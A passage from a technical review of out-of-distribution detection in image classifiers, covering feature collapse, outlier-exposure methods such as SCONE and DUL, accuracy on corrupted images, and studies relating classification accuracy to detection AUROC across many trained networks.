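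Part of the answer is that a network can form tight clusters without losing the information that distinguishes unfamiliar images. NC1 describes only familiar images, while detection also depends on the features of unfamiliar ones. Suppose cats have an average value of 1 on some feature, and a detector scores images by their distance from 1. If a fox has a value of 0.5 and the cats have a standard deviation of 0.5, 68% of cats are closer to 1 than the fox is, so AUROC is 68%. If training reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 and leaves the fox at 0.5, AUROC rises to almost 100%. But if training also moves the fox to 0.9, AUROC is 68% again. If the network has discarded whatever distinguishes foxes from cats, the fox may even have a value of exactly 1 and be scored as more familiar than any cat.

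Tightening a class's features therefore helps detect unfamiliar images only when their features stay outside that class. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) makes the related argument that collapse helps classification by concentrating features in a few directions, but makes detectors miss unfamiliar images with simple structures.

The choice of score explains some of the remaining differences. Abbasi's results suggest that tighter clusters can make distances more informative, while smoothing makes logits less informative.

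Tighter feature clusters don't always improve distance-based detection scores. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without centre loss, which pulls each image's features towards the centre of its class. Centre loss raised accuracy from 93.11% to 93.40% but lowered average AUROC from 94.83% to 93.66%. The detection score, which relied partly on Mahalanobis distance, did worse on all three test sets. Ray suggests that overly tight clusters reduce the margins between classes and distort the covariance used to compute this distance.

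The evidence for that explanation is weak. The comparison used a single training run for each version, and when Ray repeated the version with centre loss five times, its AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.85 points. The detector also combined three signals in a small network trained partly on images of house numbers. One of the test sets also consisted of house numbers, though the images were different.

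Comparing layers can also lead to a different conclusion from comparing networks. The table shows NC1 in the projector and average FPR95 (%) for versions of Harun and colleagues' VGG17, ordered from most to least collapsed.

| Version | NC1 | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier also frozen as a simplex | 0.088 | 69.49 |
| No entropy regularisation | 0.260 | 67.46 |
| Wider projector | 0.320 | 69.73 |
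| One-layer projector | 0.375 | 87.37 |
| Full method | 0.393 | 65.10 |
| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74.00 |
| Projector output not scaled to length 1 | 0.579 | 68.93 |

The most collapsed version was not the best at detection, and two versions with nearly equal NC1 differed by 22 points in FPR95. Across Harun and colleagues' ten versions, the correlation between NC1 and FPR95 is only 0.07, or about 0.2 without the one-layer projector. In ViT-Tiny, their method improved detection even though the projector was less collapsed than the plain network's features. The strong correlation across layers therefore doesn't hold across networks trained in different ways, at least for the energy score.

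The effect of freezing the classifier as a simplex also depends on the unfamiliar dataset. Freezing cut FPR95 from 48.23% to 26.45% on CIFAR-100 images, but raised it from 42.35% to 73.04% on flowers and from 76.32% to 96.05% on pets. An average over eight datasets hides these opposite effects. A simple division into near and far datasets doesn't explain them, since flowers are not among the known classes and look little like most of them.

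Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores for detecting unfamiliar data on networks trained on four image datasets. For each pair of networks, they measured how much the two differed in collapse and in which scores worked best. These two differences had correlations of 0.37 to 0.70, depending on the type of network and training method, and were still associated after accounting for performance on familiar data. Scores that compare features with class means or decision boundaries did better in more collapsed networks, while scores based on gradients, or on how well a few main directions can reconstruct the features, did better in less collapsed ones.

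They then used collapse measurements from one convolutional design, VGG-13, to choose shortlists of about eight of the 22 scores for another, ResNet-18. The gap to the best available result was 55–80% smaller for the best score on a shortlist than for the strongest single score. Part of this advantage comes from trying several scores, because random shortlists of the same length also beat the single score, though by less. On 47 ImageNet networks and on vision transformers, random shortlists did about as well as the chosen ones.

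These results concern which score works best at a given degree of collapse, not whether more collapse improves detection overall. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that their correlations may not be causal. They propose training networks with controlled degrees of collapse and checking whether the best scores change as predicted. Harun and colleagues have already trained networks of this kind but tested them with only one score.

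## Experiments with altered images of known classes

ID accuracy is measured only on clean images, so a method can leave it intact and still make a network worse at classifying known objects in poor conditions. Outlier exposure carries this risk because training usually includes no altered images of known classes. A noisy photograph of a cat may share odd textures with the outliers, so the network's confidence may fall on that photograph too. The labelled training examples correct this effect only for clean images.

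Lower confidence makes a prediction easier to overturn, though it doesn't change the prediction by itself. If the "cat" logit is 4 higher than the next-highest logit, noise that changes the difference by 3 doesn't alter the prediction, but the same noise can reverse a lead of 1.

Zhang and colleagues, who derived the sensitive-robust bound, measured this uncertainty in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned with the energy margin loss. When the outliers came from ImageNet-RC, a shrunken copy of ImageNet, average entropy on altered images rose from 0.11 to 1.05 (an even split over ten classes would give 2.30), and accuracy on noisy images fell from 87.35% to 79.03%. When the outliers came from TIN-597, entropy rose only to 0.14, but accuracy still fell to 83.67%. Rising uncertainty therefore probably explains only part of the drop in accuracy.

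### Eight methods compared

Zhang and colleagues compared a plain network, scored by MSP, with seven methods that also train on outliers. Three of these are the uniform target, energy margin and prior network methods described earlier. POEM selects the outliers closest to the boundary with familiar data. WOODS and SCONE come from research on learning from unlabelled mixtures, and Decoupled Uncertainty Learning (DUL) is Zhang and colleagues' own method.

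The experiments used a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Shifted accuracy is the accuracy on test images with modest Gaussian noise, and FPR95 is averaged over six unfamiliar datasets of house numbers, textures and scenes. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs, with ImageNet-RC as the source of outliers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 ID accuracy | CIFAR-10 shifted accuracy | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 ID accuracy | CIFAR-100 shifted accuracy | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
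|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 96.11 | 87.35 | 41.96 | 80.99 | 55.95 | 74.63 |
| Uniform target | 96.04 | 72.57 | 6.63 | 80.21 | 45.48 | 22.29 |
| Energy margin | 96.10 | 79.03 | 3.61 | 80.53 | 48.14 | 13.47 |
| Prior network | 95.69 | 85.52 | 4.28 | 78.90 | 50.14 | 18.36 |
| POEM | 94.32 | 78.89 | 3.32 | 78.15 | 42.18 | 9.89 |
| WOODS | 96.01 | 80.14 | 7.12 | 80.69 | 54.38 | 38.15 |
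| SCONE | 95.96 | 78.80 | 7.02 | 80.80 | 56.73 | 47.60 |
| DUL | 96.02 | 88.01 | 5.89 | 81.30 | 56.27 | 12.49 |

On CIFAR-10, every method except DUL lost shifted accuracy, by 1.8 to 14.8 points, while most of them kept ID accuracy within half a point of the plain network's. Checking only ID accuracy and detection would therefore have missed the loss. The pattern is similar on CIFAR-100, except that SCONE made a small gain, well within its variation between runs.

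The size of the loss depended on the outliers as well as the method. When Zhang and colleagues replaced ImageNet-RC with TIN-597 as the outlier set for CIFAR-10, the loss with the uniform target fell from 14.8 points to 6.8, but the loss with the prior network rose from 1.8 to 8.1.

Varying the weight of the outlier loss gives better evidence that this loss causes the damage. A weight of 0.0005 on the uniform target cut FPR95 from 35.15% to 8.36% and raised the error rate on noisy CIFAR-10 images from 9.55% to 13.58%. A weight a thousand times larger cut FPR95 by less than 3 more points and added another 5 points of error. Small weights sometimes improved detection without raising the error rate. The smallest weight on the energy loss lowered FPR95 from 20.57% to 14.69% and left the error rate at 9.46%. Much of the harm in the table may therefore come from weights set higher than necessary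 for detection.

In a separate test, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outliers from TIN-597. Training with the uniform target lowered accuracy on altered images by more than 10%. It also clearly lowered ID accuracy, which it hardly did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Detection improved on most unfamiliar datasets but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers.

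### Which alterations suffer

Zhang and colleagues also tested 15 kinds of corruption. The table shows error rates (%) on CIFAR-10 for the plain network and for the uniform target with each outlier collection.

| Corruption | Plain network | Uniform target, ImageNet-RC | Uniform target, TIN-597 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 53.35 | 67.20 | 65.68 |
| Glass blur | 42.35 | 81.99 | 51.96 |
| Frost | 18.02 | 31.78 | 24.64 |
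| Fog | 9.61 | 11.43 | 10.56 |
| Contrast | 18.19 | 16.99 | 16.38 |
| JPEG compression | 18.61 | 21.37 | 41.25 |
| Average of all 15 | 23.64 | 32.42 | 30.00 |

Accuracy fell sharply on images with noise or glass blur, hardly fell on images with fog, and rose slightly on low-contrast images. The effects also depended on the outlier collection. Training on ImageNet-RC nearly doubled the error rate for glass blur, while training on TIN-597 more than doubled it for JPEG compression. With the energy margin, the error rate for compression was likewise much lower for ImageNet-RC (22.69%) than for TIN-597 (51.31%). One possible reason, which Zhang and colleagues did not test, is that the network learns surface traits that happen to distinguish a particular outlier collection from CIFAR, such as compression artefacts, and then treats them as signs of an unfamiliar object.

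Their ImageNet experiment fits the same idea. They took 200 ImageNet classes as familiar and the other 800 as outliers, so the two groups had the same source and resolution and differed mainly in their classes. The average error rate over the 15 corruptions was 57.9% for the plain ResNet-18 and between 56.9% and 58.5% for the methods trained on outliers. Of the five methods other than DUL, three reduced FPR95 compared with MSP on the plain network, by up to 6.5 points, but scoring the plain network by its largest logit did as well as the best of them.

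### SCONE

A network in use receives altered images of known classes as well as unfamiliar ones, and nobody has labelled either. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, proposed to train on such data. They describe it as a mixture of three distributions:

$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi_c-\pi_s)\,P_I + \pi_c\,P_{\text{cov}} + \pi_s\,P_{\text{sem}}$$

$P_I$ is the distribution of familiar images, $P_{\text{cov}}$ that of altered images of known classes, and $P_{\text{sem}}$ that of images of no known class. In the mixture, $\pi_c$ is the share of altered images and $\pi_s$ is the share of images of no known class. The training algorithm isn't given the group that each image in the mixture belongs to.

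The older method WOODS starts from a trained classifier and flags any image whose energy score is below zero. It trains the network to flag as much of the mixture as possible, subject to two constraints. At most 5% of the labelled familiar images may be flagged, and the classification loss on those images must stay below a limit. These constraints stop the network from flagging everything, but they apply only to clean images. The easiest solution is therefore to draw the boundary tightly around the clean images and flag noisy images of cats along with the unfamiliar images.

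SCONE changes one number. Labelled familiar images must score above a margin $m$ instead of above zero:

$$\text{share of labelled familiar images with } S_{\text{energy}}(x) \le m \;\;\text{is at most } 5\%$$

If clean images of cats score above 10 and the network's outputs change gradually between similar images, a slightly noisy image of a cat is unlikely to score below zero. Bai and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with a mixture that was half noisy images and one tenth house numbers. The table shows the effect of the margin, in per cent. The last column gives the share of a held-out mixture that the detector flagged.

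| Margin $m$ | Shifted accuracy | ID accuracy | FPR95 | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (WOODS) | 52.76 | 94.86 | 2.11 | 58.49 |
| 2 | 58.47 | 95.00 | 3.19 | 55.54 |
| 10 | 84.69 | 94.65 | 10.86 | 17.30 |
| 20 | 84.57 | 94.81 | 19.04 | 16.23 |
| 50 | 84.56 | 94.83 | 19.24 | 16.20 |

Without a margin, the detector flagged almost exactly the 60% of images that were noisy or unfamiliar. At $m=10$ it flagged 17%. Bai and colleagues use this sudden drop, which they can detect without labels, to choose the margin. Only a tenth of the mixture was unfamiliar, so at that margin the detector still flagged at least 8% of the images of known classes.

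SCONE had almost the same ID accuracy as WOODS, but its shifted accuracy was 32 points higher and its FPR95 was five times as high. Across 19 kinds of corruption, SCONE had higher shifted accuracy than WOODS on 18 and higher FPR95 on 18. On 100 ImageNet classes, shifted accuracy was 65.34% with SCONE and 44.46% with WOODS, while FPR95 was 27.13% and 10.50%, respectively. There is therefore still a trade-off between shifted accuracy and FPR95, and the margin sets the balance between them.

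SCONE can still beat ordinary training on both shifted accuracy and detection. Its shifted accuracy was 84.69%, compared with 75.05% for a plain network. On house numbers, its FPR95 was 10.86%, compared with 35.59% for the plain network with the energy score. The advantage in detection varies between test sets. On Textures, SCONE had an FPR95 of 37.15%, while the plain network with the Mahalanobis score had 15.00%.

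Bai and colleagues also prove a result for two classes. Suppose that every altered image lies within a distance $\delta$ of a familiar image of the same class in feature space, and that the difference between the two logits changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If every familiar image is classified correctly and scores above the margin, then every altered image is classified correctly too, provided that

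$$m > \log 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}L\delta.$$

With $L\delta=4$, a margin of 2.7 is enough. The guarantee needs a fixed limit on $L$, because a network could otherwise reach any margin by multiplying all its logits by a constant, which increases $L$ by the same factor. The guarantee also does not cover detection. The proof sets the two logits to $f/2$ and $-f/2$, so the energy score is never below $\log 2$ and the detector would accept every input, including unfamiliar ones.

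SCONE's gains in accuracy depend on having altered images in the unlabelled mixture. With none, its accuracy on altered test images was 76.52%, compared with 76.44% for WOODS. With noisy images making up 90% of the mixture, SCONE's accuracy was 86.18% and that of WOODS was 52.84%. The test images had the same kind of noise as the mixture, so these experiments show that SCONE can adapt to an alteration present in its unlabelled training data, but they are weaker evidence about other alterations.

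This explains SCONE's poor result in the comparison of eight methods. Zhang and colleagues left altered images out of SCONE's training mixture, to match the conditions of the other methods, and set SCONE's margin to 1. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, a margin of 1 raised shifted accuracy by less than 3 points. The comparison is fair for users who have no altered images to train on, but it doesn't test SCONE the way its designers intended it to be used.

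### Decoupled Uncertainty Learning

DUL tries to make outliers detectable without making the network less sure of their class. Instead of softmax probabilities, the network produces a positive number $\alpha_k$ for each class. Together these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Its average is the prediction:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0},\qquad \alpha_0=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k$$

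Suppose the values for cat, dog and airplane are 90, 5 and 5 for one image and 18, 1 and 1 for another. Both images get a prediction of 90% "cat", but the distribution is more spread out around that prediction for the second. Zhang and colleagues call this spread "distributional uncertainty" and measure it by differential entropy, which is about −4.9 for the first image and −4.0 for the second. The detector flags images with high distributional uncertainty.

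Overall uncertainty is the entropy of the prediction. Data uncertainty is the part of this that would remain if the right class probabilities were known, for instance because an image could be either a cat or a dog.

Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the familiar images.
2. For each outlier, record this classifier's prediction $p_0$ and distributional uncertainty $h_0$.
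3. Fine-tune the network on familiar images with cross-entropy, as usual.
4. At the same time, penalise the network for each outlier $x'$ whose distributional uncertainty $h$ has not risen by at least a margin $m$, and for any change in its prediction.

In the usual case, the loss on outliers is

$$\lambda\max\bigl(0,\;h_0+m-h\bigr)+\gamma\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(x')\,\|\,p_0(x')\bigr).$$

If the original classifier gave a fox a 70% probability of being a dog, the second term keeps that probability near 70%, whereas ordinary outlier exposure would push it towards an even split. Overall uncertainty stays about the same while distributional uncertainty rises, so data uncertainty must fall, and measurements on Textures showed that it did.

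On CIFAR-10, DUL cut FPR95 from 41.96% to 5.89% and kept both kinds of accuracy, but it did not improve shifted accuracy. The 0.66-point gain in shifted accuracy over the plain network is about the size of the variation between runs, and the average error rate over all 15 corruptions was 23.71%, against 23.64% for the plain network. The energy margin, the prior network and POEM all had a lower FPR95 than DUL with the same outliers. With TIN-597, DUL had the lowest FPR95, at 6.87%.

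Zhang and colleagues also added the prediction-preserving term to two older methods. With the energy margin, shifted accuracy rose from 79.03% to 87.45% and FPR95 rose from 3.61% to 6.17%, close to DUL's own results, though ID accuracy fell by almost one percentage point. With the uniform target, shifted accuracy recovered to 87.41%, but FPR95 rose from 6.63% to 29.56%.

The difference arises because the energy score can fall without any change in the class probabilities, so a network can satisfy both terms of the loss. MSP depends only on those probabilities, so keeping them fixed on outliers leaves it little room to fall. The essential requirement therefore seems to be a score that can change independently of the class probabilities. The Dirichlet distribution is one way to get such a score. In the ImageNet experiments, DUL used $\alpha_0$ in place of differential entropy, with $\alpha_k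 = e^{\max(0,z_k)}$. The logarithm of $\alpha_0$ is then the energy score with negative logits replaced by zero.

### How much of the trade-off remains

Zhang and colleagues present DUL as the first method to reach state-of-the-art detection without reducing performance on altered images. Their results support this for the corruptions and outliers they used. The same network could keep its accuracy on noisy images and still detect most of the unfamiliar images, so the performance losses seen with other methods were avoidable.

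The claim is less secure as a general statement. DUL still needs outliers, a limitation Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and how well it detects unfamiliar data depends on which outliers it uses. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, FPR95 on photographs of places was 21.05% with ImageNet-RC as the outliers and 65.35% with TIN-597. On cropped scenes from another dataset, however, it was 44.65% with ImageNet-RC and 7.05% with TIN-597. The method's settings, including the margins and the measure of distributional uncertainty, also changed between experiments. All the alterations were computer-generated corruptions, so results might differ for drawings of known classes or images from a different hospital's scanner.

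A more basic problem is that shifted accuracy counts a prediction as correct even if the detector would have flagged the image. If a user discards flagged images, correct predictions on them are of no use. On CIFAR-10, with ImageNet-RC as outliers, distributional uncertainty under DUL rose from −21.23 on clean images to −14.58 at the highest noise level, though it rose further without DUL. Some noisy images that the classifier gets right are therefore likely to be flagged. Rejecting them may be sensible if the noise is severe, as *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* argues for corrupted images in general. But the conflict then remains for the system as a whole, because the loss now comes from withheld answers rather than wrong ones.

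Full-spectrum detection addresses this by counting altered images of known classes as familiar when evaluating the detector. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports both this kind of test and accuracy on altered images. Its method adjusts a trained network's internal activations at test time, without outliers or retraining. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this and similar methods matched the average accuracy of the unmodified network, with gains on some corruptions offset by losses on others. In the full-spectrum tests on ImageNet, the paper's method did about as well as most competing methods but worse than ASH. Post-hoc methods like these thus avoid the damage that outlier training can do.

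Li and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that developers must choose deliberately between classifying altered images and detecting them. They point out that network designs and data augmentation are meant to keep predictions the same when an image changes in irrelevant ways, so those predictions are a poor way to detect such changes. This objection applies to detectors of altered images, but it doesn't rule out a system that classifies noisy images of a known class, such as cats, and flags images of an unknown class, such as foxes. SCONE and DUL attempt this, but Li and colleagues tested neither.

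Joint gains are also possible without outliers, as RegMixup showed on CIFAR-10, though its improvement in detection was much smaller than DUL's.

*Temp-SCONE* (Naiknaware, Singh et al., 2025) measured ID accuracy, shifted accuracy and FPR95 as the familiar data changed over time. The data were photographs from ten successive periods and American school portraits spanning a century, altered with Gaussian noise. The method adds a penalty to SCONE when the network's confidence changes too much from one period to the next. With a vision transformer on the ten-period photographs, Temp-SCONE had higher ID and shifted accuracy than SCONE, and the lowest FPR95 in the later periods. With a WideResNet, shifted accuracy rose, but ID accuracy was slightly lower at first and detection results were mixed.

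When the familiar data changed abruptly across a sequence of four separate datasets, the penalty made no difference. For both methods, FPR95 rose sharply after the first dataset and both kinds of accuracy fell. Naiknaware and colleagues compared their method only with SCONE, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the claim that DUL removes the trade-off. The results suggest that a balance between accuracy and detection reached on one dataset may not last when the data changes.

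## Comparisons across many trained models

A controlled experiment compares a few networks that differ in one choice. Researchers can also measure many already trained networks and check whether the more accurate ones are better at detecting unfamiliar images. This covers far more of the networks people use, but those networks usually differ from each other in several ways.

### Early evidence that accuracy helps

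In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found that classifiers that are more accurate on known classes also tend to handle new ones better, although one might expect their features to be too closely fitted to the known classes. They trained a small convolutional network on some classes of a dataset, such as six of the ten in CIFAR-10, and used images from the remaining classes as unfamiliar data. They compared ordinary cross-entropy training, scored by MSP, with two versions of ARPL, a method that learns a point for each class to represent everything outside it.

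Across datasets and methods, the Pearson correlation between ID accuracy and AUROC was 0.95, where 1 means that all points lie on a rising straight line and 0 means that there is no linear trend. However, this figure pools datasets of very different difficulty. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and to separate from other digits, while both tasks are hard on TinyImageNet. Differences between datasets would therefore produce a high correlation even if improving a network on any one dataset did not improve detection.

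Two further tests avoid this problem. In the first, Vaze and colleagues took networks of several designs trained on ImageNet and tested them on two sets of 1,000 other classes. The correlation was 0.88 for the set closer in meaning to the known classes and 0.63 for the more distant one. Among ResNets alone, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00 respectively.

In the second test, they improved the training of one small network step by step. The network learned 20 TinyImageNet classes, and the other 180 were unfamiliar. The table gives the results for some of the steps, in per cent, with the largest logit as the score.

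| Training | ID accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, basic augmentation | 64.3 | 69.6 |
| 200 epochs, better learning-rate schedule | 77.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, stronger augmentation | 79.8 | 76.6 |
| 600 epochs | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Gradual start and label smoothing added | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| Five such networks combined | 85.3 | 84.0 |

Accuracy and AUROC rose together, but not at a constant rate. The second row gained 13.4 points of accuracy and 5.2 of AUROC over the first, or about 0.4 points of AUROC per point of accuracy. The gradual start and label smoothing added 4.8 points of AUROC but only 1.7 of accuracy, or about 2.8 per point. If accuracy itself drove detection, the two rates should be similar. More likely, each training change affects the scores differently and usually happens to raise accuracy.

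Earlier papers had reported an AUROC of 57.7% on this task for the MSP baseline, and their new methods easily beat it. Training the classifier better and using its largest logit as the score raised the baseline to 83.0%. Averaged over six benchmarks, the improved baseline gained 15.6 points and slightly surpassed the best published methods. The earlier baseline had trained for only 30 epochs, which explains part of the old gap.

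Vaze and colleagues offer two explanations, the first based on calibration. With unlimited data, cross-entropy training would produce probabilities that match the true frequencies, so a network with lower test error should be closer to that ideal and give low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. However, calibration is a property of familiar images, so a perfectly calibrated network can still be confident about a class it has never seen.

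Their second explanation is based on measurements showing that features grew longer during training, much more for known classes than for unfamiliar ones. Longer features reduce cross-entropy loss on images that are easy for the network to classify, while shorter features reduce it on hard images. If unfamiliar images behave like hard ones, further training should separate them from familiar images. The largest logit should then detect them better than MSP, because softmax discards much of the information about feature length.

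The trend was also less clear at very high accuracies, possibly because AUROC was then close to its maximum or because the relationship itself weakens.

### Hundreds of ImageNet networks

A much larger survey supports the second possibility. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested 525 publicly available ImageNet classifiers, mainly with MSP. They drew unfamiliar images from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that includes ImageNet's thousand classes. They first removed classes that overlapped with the known ones, such as "bear", which includes the known class "brown bear".

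They then built a separate test for each network. They averaged its confidence on 150 images of every unfamiliar class, sorted the classes by that average, and formed groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes. They used eleven of these groups, from easiest to hardest, as difficulty levels and tested the network on other images of the same classes. Some classes were hard for every network. For example, each of the 525 classified more than half the pictures of viceroy butterflies as monarchs, a known class that looks almost identical.

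Accuracy had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.65 with AUROC averaged over the levels. Among the most accurate fifth of the networks, the correlation was only 0.34 to 0.43, depending on the level. For those networks, how well MSP separated right answers from wrong ones correlated more strongly with AUROC, at 0.54 to 0.77.

Because the tests are tailored to each network, two networks may be tested on different classes at the same difficulty level. A higher AUROC therefore means that a network does better on the classes that are moderately hard for it, but not necessarily that it does better on the same images.

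Changing the score affected the networks very differently. Using the largest logit instead of MSP worsened detection for most networks but improved it by 10.6% for the best one, a large vision transformer. ODIN, which softens the probabilities and slightly alters each image to raise the network's confidence before scoring it, helped most networks and harmed others. The ranking of networks by detection performance therefore depends on the detector, and the correlation between detection performance and accuracy can too.

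### Accuracy lowered by wrong labels

*A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) applied 20 post-hoc detectors to 396 classifiers, some of them trained on faulty labels. The classifiers came from three network designs and 22 sets of labels, with three training runs for each combination and two saved versions of each run. Some label sets were correct, and the others had 9% to 40% errors. Some of the errors were real mistakes by human annotators, and others were artificial.

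Wrong labels made unfamiliar images harder to detect. On CIFAR-10, a label error rate of 9% lowered the median AUROC by more than 5%. The link between accuracy and detection performance varied widely across detectors. It was strongest for MSP and generally weaker for detectors that use earlier layers.

At the same rate of label errors, human mistakes and random errors led to similar classification accuracy, but most detectors performed better with human mistakes. On CIFAR-100, MSP's best AUROC across the classifiers was 79.9% with correct labels. With 40% of labels wrong, it was 70.9% for human mistakes and 66.9% for random errors.

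GRAM, a detector that checks whether features at several depths vary together as they did in training, reached 82.6% with random label errors and 82.9% with correct labels. A large loss of classification accuracy therefore does not necessarily ruin detection. But GRAM's results depended heavily on the network design, and with designs other than ResNet-18 they were often worse than guessing.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues explain the strong correlation for MSP by splitting the familiar images into those the network classifies correctly and those it misclassifies. MSP separated the correctly classified images well from unfamiliar ones. For the misclassified images, its median AUROC was about 50%, no better than guessing, and more accurate networks did hardly better. The researchers object that the advice to improve detection by improving the classifier does not account for this failure.

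### The arithmetic that links accuracy to AUROC

This explanation has an exact form. AUROC compares a random familiar image with a random unfamiliar one. If the network's accuracy is $a$, the random familiar image is one that it classifies correctly with probability $a$, and one that it gets wrong with probability $1-a$. Therefore

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}},$$

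where $A_{\text{correct}}$ is the AUROC calculated from only the correctly classified familiar images and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the AUROC calculated from only the misclassified ones. The unfamiliar images are the same in both. The equation holds for any detector, provided that $a$ is the accuracy on the familiar images used to measure AUROC.

Suppose $A_{\text{correct}}$ is 90% and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is 50%. AUROC is then 74% at an accuracy of 60% and 88% at an accuracy of 95%. AUROC therefore rises with accuracy even if the network becomes no better at separating either group from unfamiliar images.

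The effect is much smaller among good ImageNet classifiers. Krumpl and colleagues found that MSP's AUROC, averaged over their 56 networks, was 90.72% for correctly classified images and 67.70% for misclassified ones. With these values, raising accuracy from 76.19% to 81% lifts AUROC from 85.2% to 86.3%, a gain of about 1.1 points. In general, the gain equals the rise in accuracy multiplied by the gap between the two AUROCs:

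| Detector | AUROC, correct images | AUROC, misclassified images | Gain in AUROC from 76.19% to 81% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72 | 67.70 | 1.11 |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.13 | 83.96 | 0.25 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 | below 0.001 |

A detector such as GRAM gains almost nothing this way, because it gives a familiar image about the same score whether or not the network classifies it correctly. This explains why correlations with accuracy are strongest for MSP.

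The calculation holds both AUROCs fixed, so it isn't a forecast. When a better network classifies more images correctly, the newly correct images are probably borderline cases with low scores, and adding them to the correct group would lower that group's AUROC. Training can also change the scores of all images at once.

The arithmetic also does not explain all of the improvement that Vaze and colleagues found on TinyImageNet, where accuracy rose by 21 points and AUROC by 14.4. Even with a gap of 40 points between the two groups, the rise in accuracy would add only 8.4 points to AUROC. The rest must come from scores that separate familiar and unfamiliar images better.

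### Fifty-six recipes for one network

Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet that differed only in their training recipe. They tested 21 post-hoc detectors on each network, using eight sets of unfamiliar images. Besides the usual near and far sets, these included handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and artificial test patterns.

The networks were split at 76.19%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe. Accuracy and AUROC had a Spearman correlation of 0.38 in the networks up to that threshold and −0.082 in those above it. The correlation across all the networks was 0.04, which does not show the change in sign.

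The rising part mostly reflects adversarial training, in which the network learns from images deliberately altered to mislead it. Stronger alterations made the networks less accurate and narrowed the differences between their logits. In one series, accuracy fell from 75.90% with no alteration to 56.15% with the strongest, and average AUROC fell from 88.90% to 74.45%. The correlation of 0.38 therefore comes largely from adversarial training and is weak evidence about other ways of making a network more accurate.

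The correlation of −0.082 is better evidence that detection stops improving as accuracy rises above the baseline than that it gets worse. It is statistically significant only because it pools thousands of combinations of network, detector and test set. It is so close to zero that accuracy in this range is almost no help in predicting how well a given combination will detect unfamiliar images.

Pooling also hides real differences between recipes, because most of the variation in AUROC comes from the detectors and test sets. When each network's AUROC is first averaged over all detectors and test sets, the correlation among the 26 networks more accurate than the baseline is about −0.5. This negative correlation comes mainly from a few types of recipe. It is close to zero among the 15 of these networks that Krumpl and colleagues class as using data augmentation.

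The table shows the averages, in per cent, for some of the recipes. The first row is the network from the adversarial series with no alteration, which amounts to ordinary training.

| Recipe | ID accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.90 | 88.90 |
| RegMixup | 76.69 | 88.14 |
| Supervised contrastive learning | 77.37 | 79.02 |
| timm A3 | 77.45 | 79.07 |
| AutoAugment | 77.52 | 89.54 |
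| Mixup | 77.55 | 84.13 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 89.72 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 79.65 |
| timm A1 | 80.14 | 84.65 |
| timm A1h | 80.15 | 75.69 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 74.33 |

AutoAugment and AugMix apply varied distortions to the training images but leave each image with a single label. CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels. Supervised contrastive learning first trains the network to produce similar features for images of the same class, then adds a classifier. The timm and TorchVision recipes come from two widely used software libraries. TorchVision 2 combines mixup, CutMix, label smoothing, strong augmentation and weight averaging over time.

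TorchVision 2 had the highest accuracy in the table and the lowest average AUROC, almost 15 points below that of ordinary training. Its high accuracy can't explain the low AUROC, because five recipes with accuracies between 77.3% and 77.7% have average AUROCs ranging from 79.02% to 89.72%. The A1 and A1h recipes differ by 0.01 points in accuracy and by 9 points in AUROC. AugMix and AutoAugment raised accuracy by more than 1.5 points over ordinary training without making detection worse.

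Mixing images and labels was more harmful, although RegMixup, which also trains on unmixed images, lost less than a point. This agrees with the smaller experiments by Pinto and colleagues. TorchVision 2 combines so many changes that its result can't show which of them were harmful.

### Which detectors lose most

Krumpl and colleagues examined the features of four networks to find out why some training recipes weaken detection. Compared with the original recipe, mixup, CutMix and TorchVision 2 made the features progressively shorter and less varied. The share of features close to zero was more than a hundred times as high with TorchVision 2 as with the original recipe.

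This limits the second explanation that Vaze and colleagues gave for their correlation. They suggested that stronger classifiers push the features of familiar images further from the origin, but here the more accurate networks had shorter features. The results also weaken their calibration argument. TorchVision 2 had a lower error rate than the original recipe but much worse calibration, with a calibration error of 41.27% against 3.62%.

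Performance fell most for detectors that rely on the size of features or logits, such as ReAct. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing the energy score, because in ordinarily trained networks such values are more typical of unfamiliar images. The table gives FPR95, in per cent, against photographs from iNaturalist.

| Recipe | Largest logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.62 | 16.75 |
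| Mixup | 57.70 | 40.46 |
| CutMix | 70.93 | 58.51 |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.52 | 88.55 |

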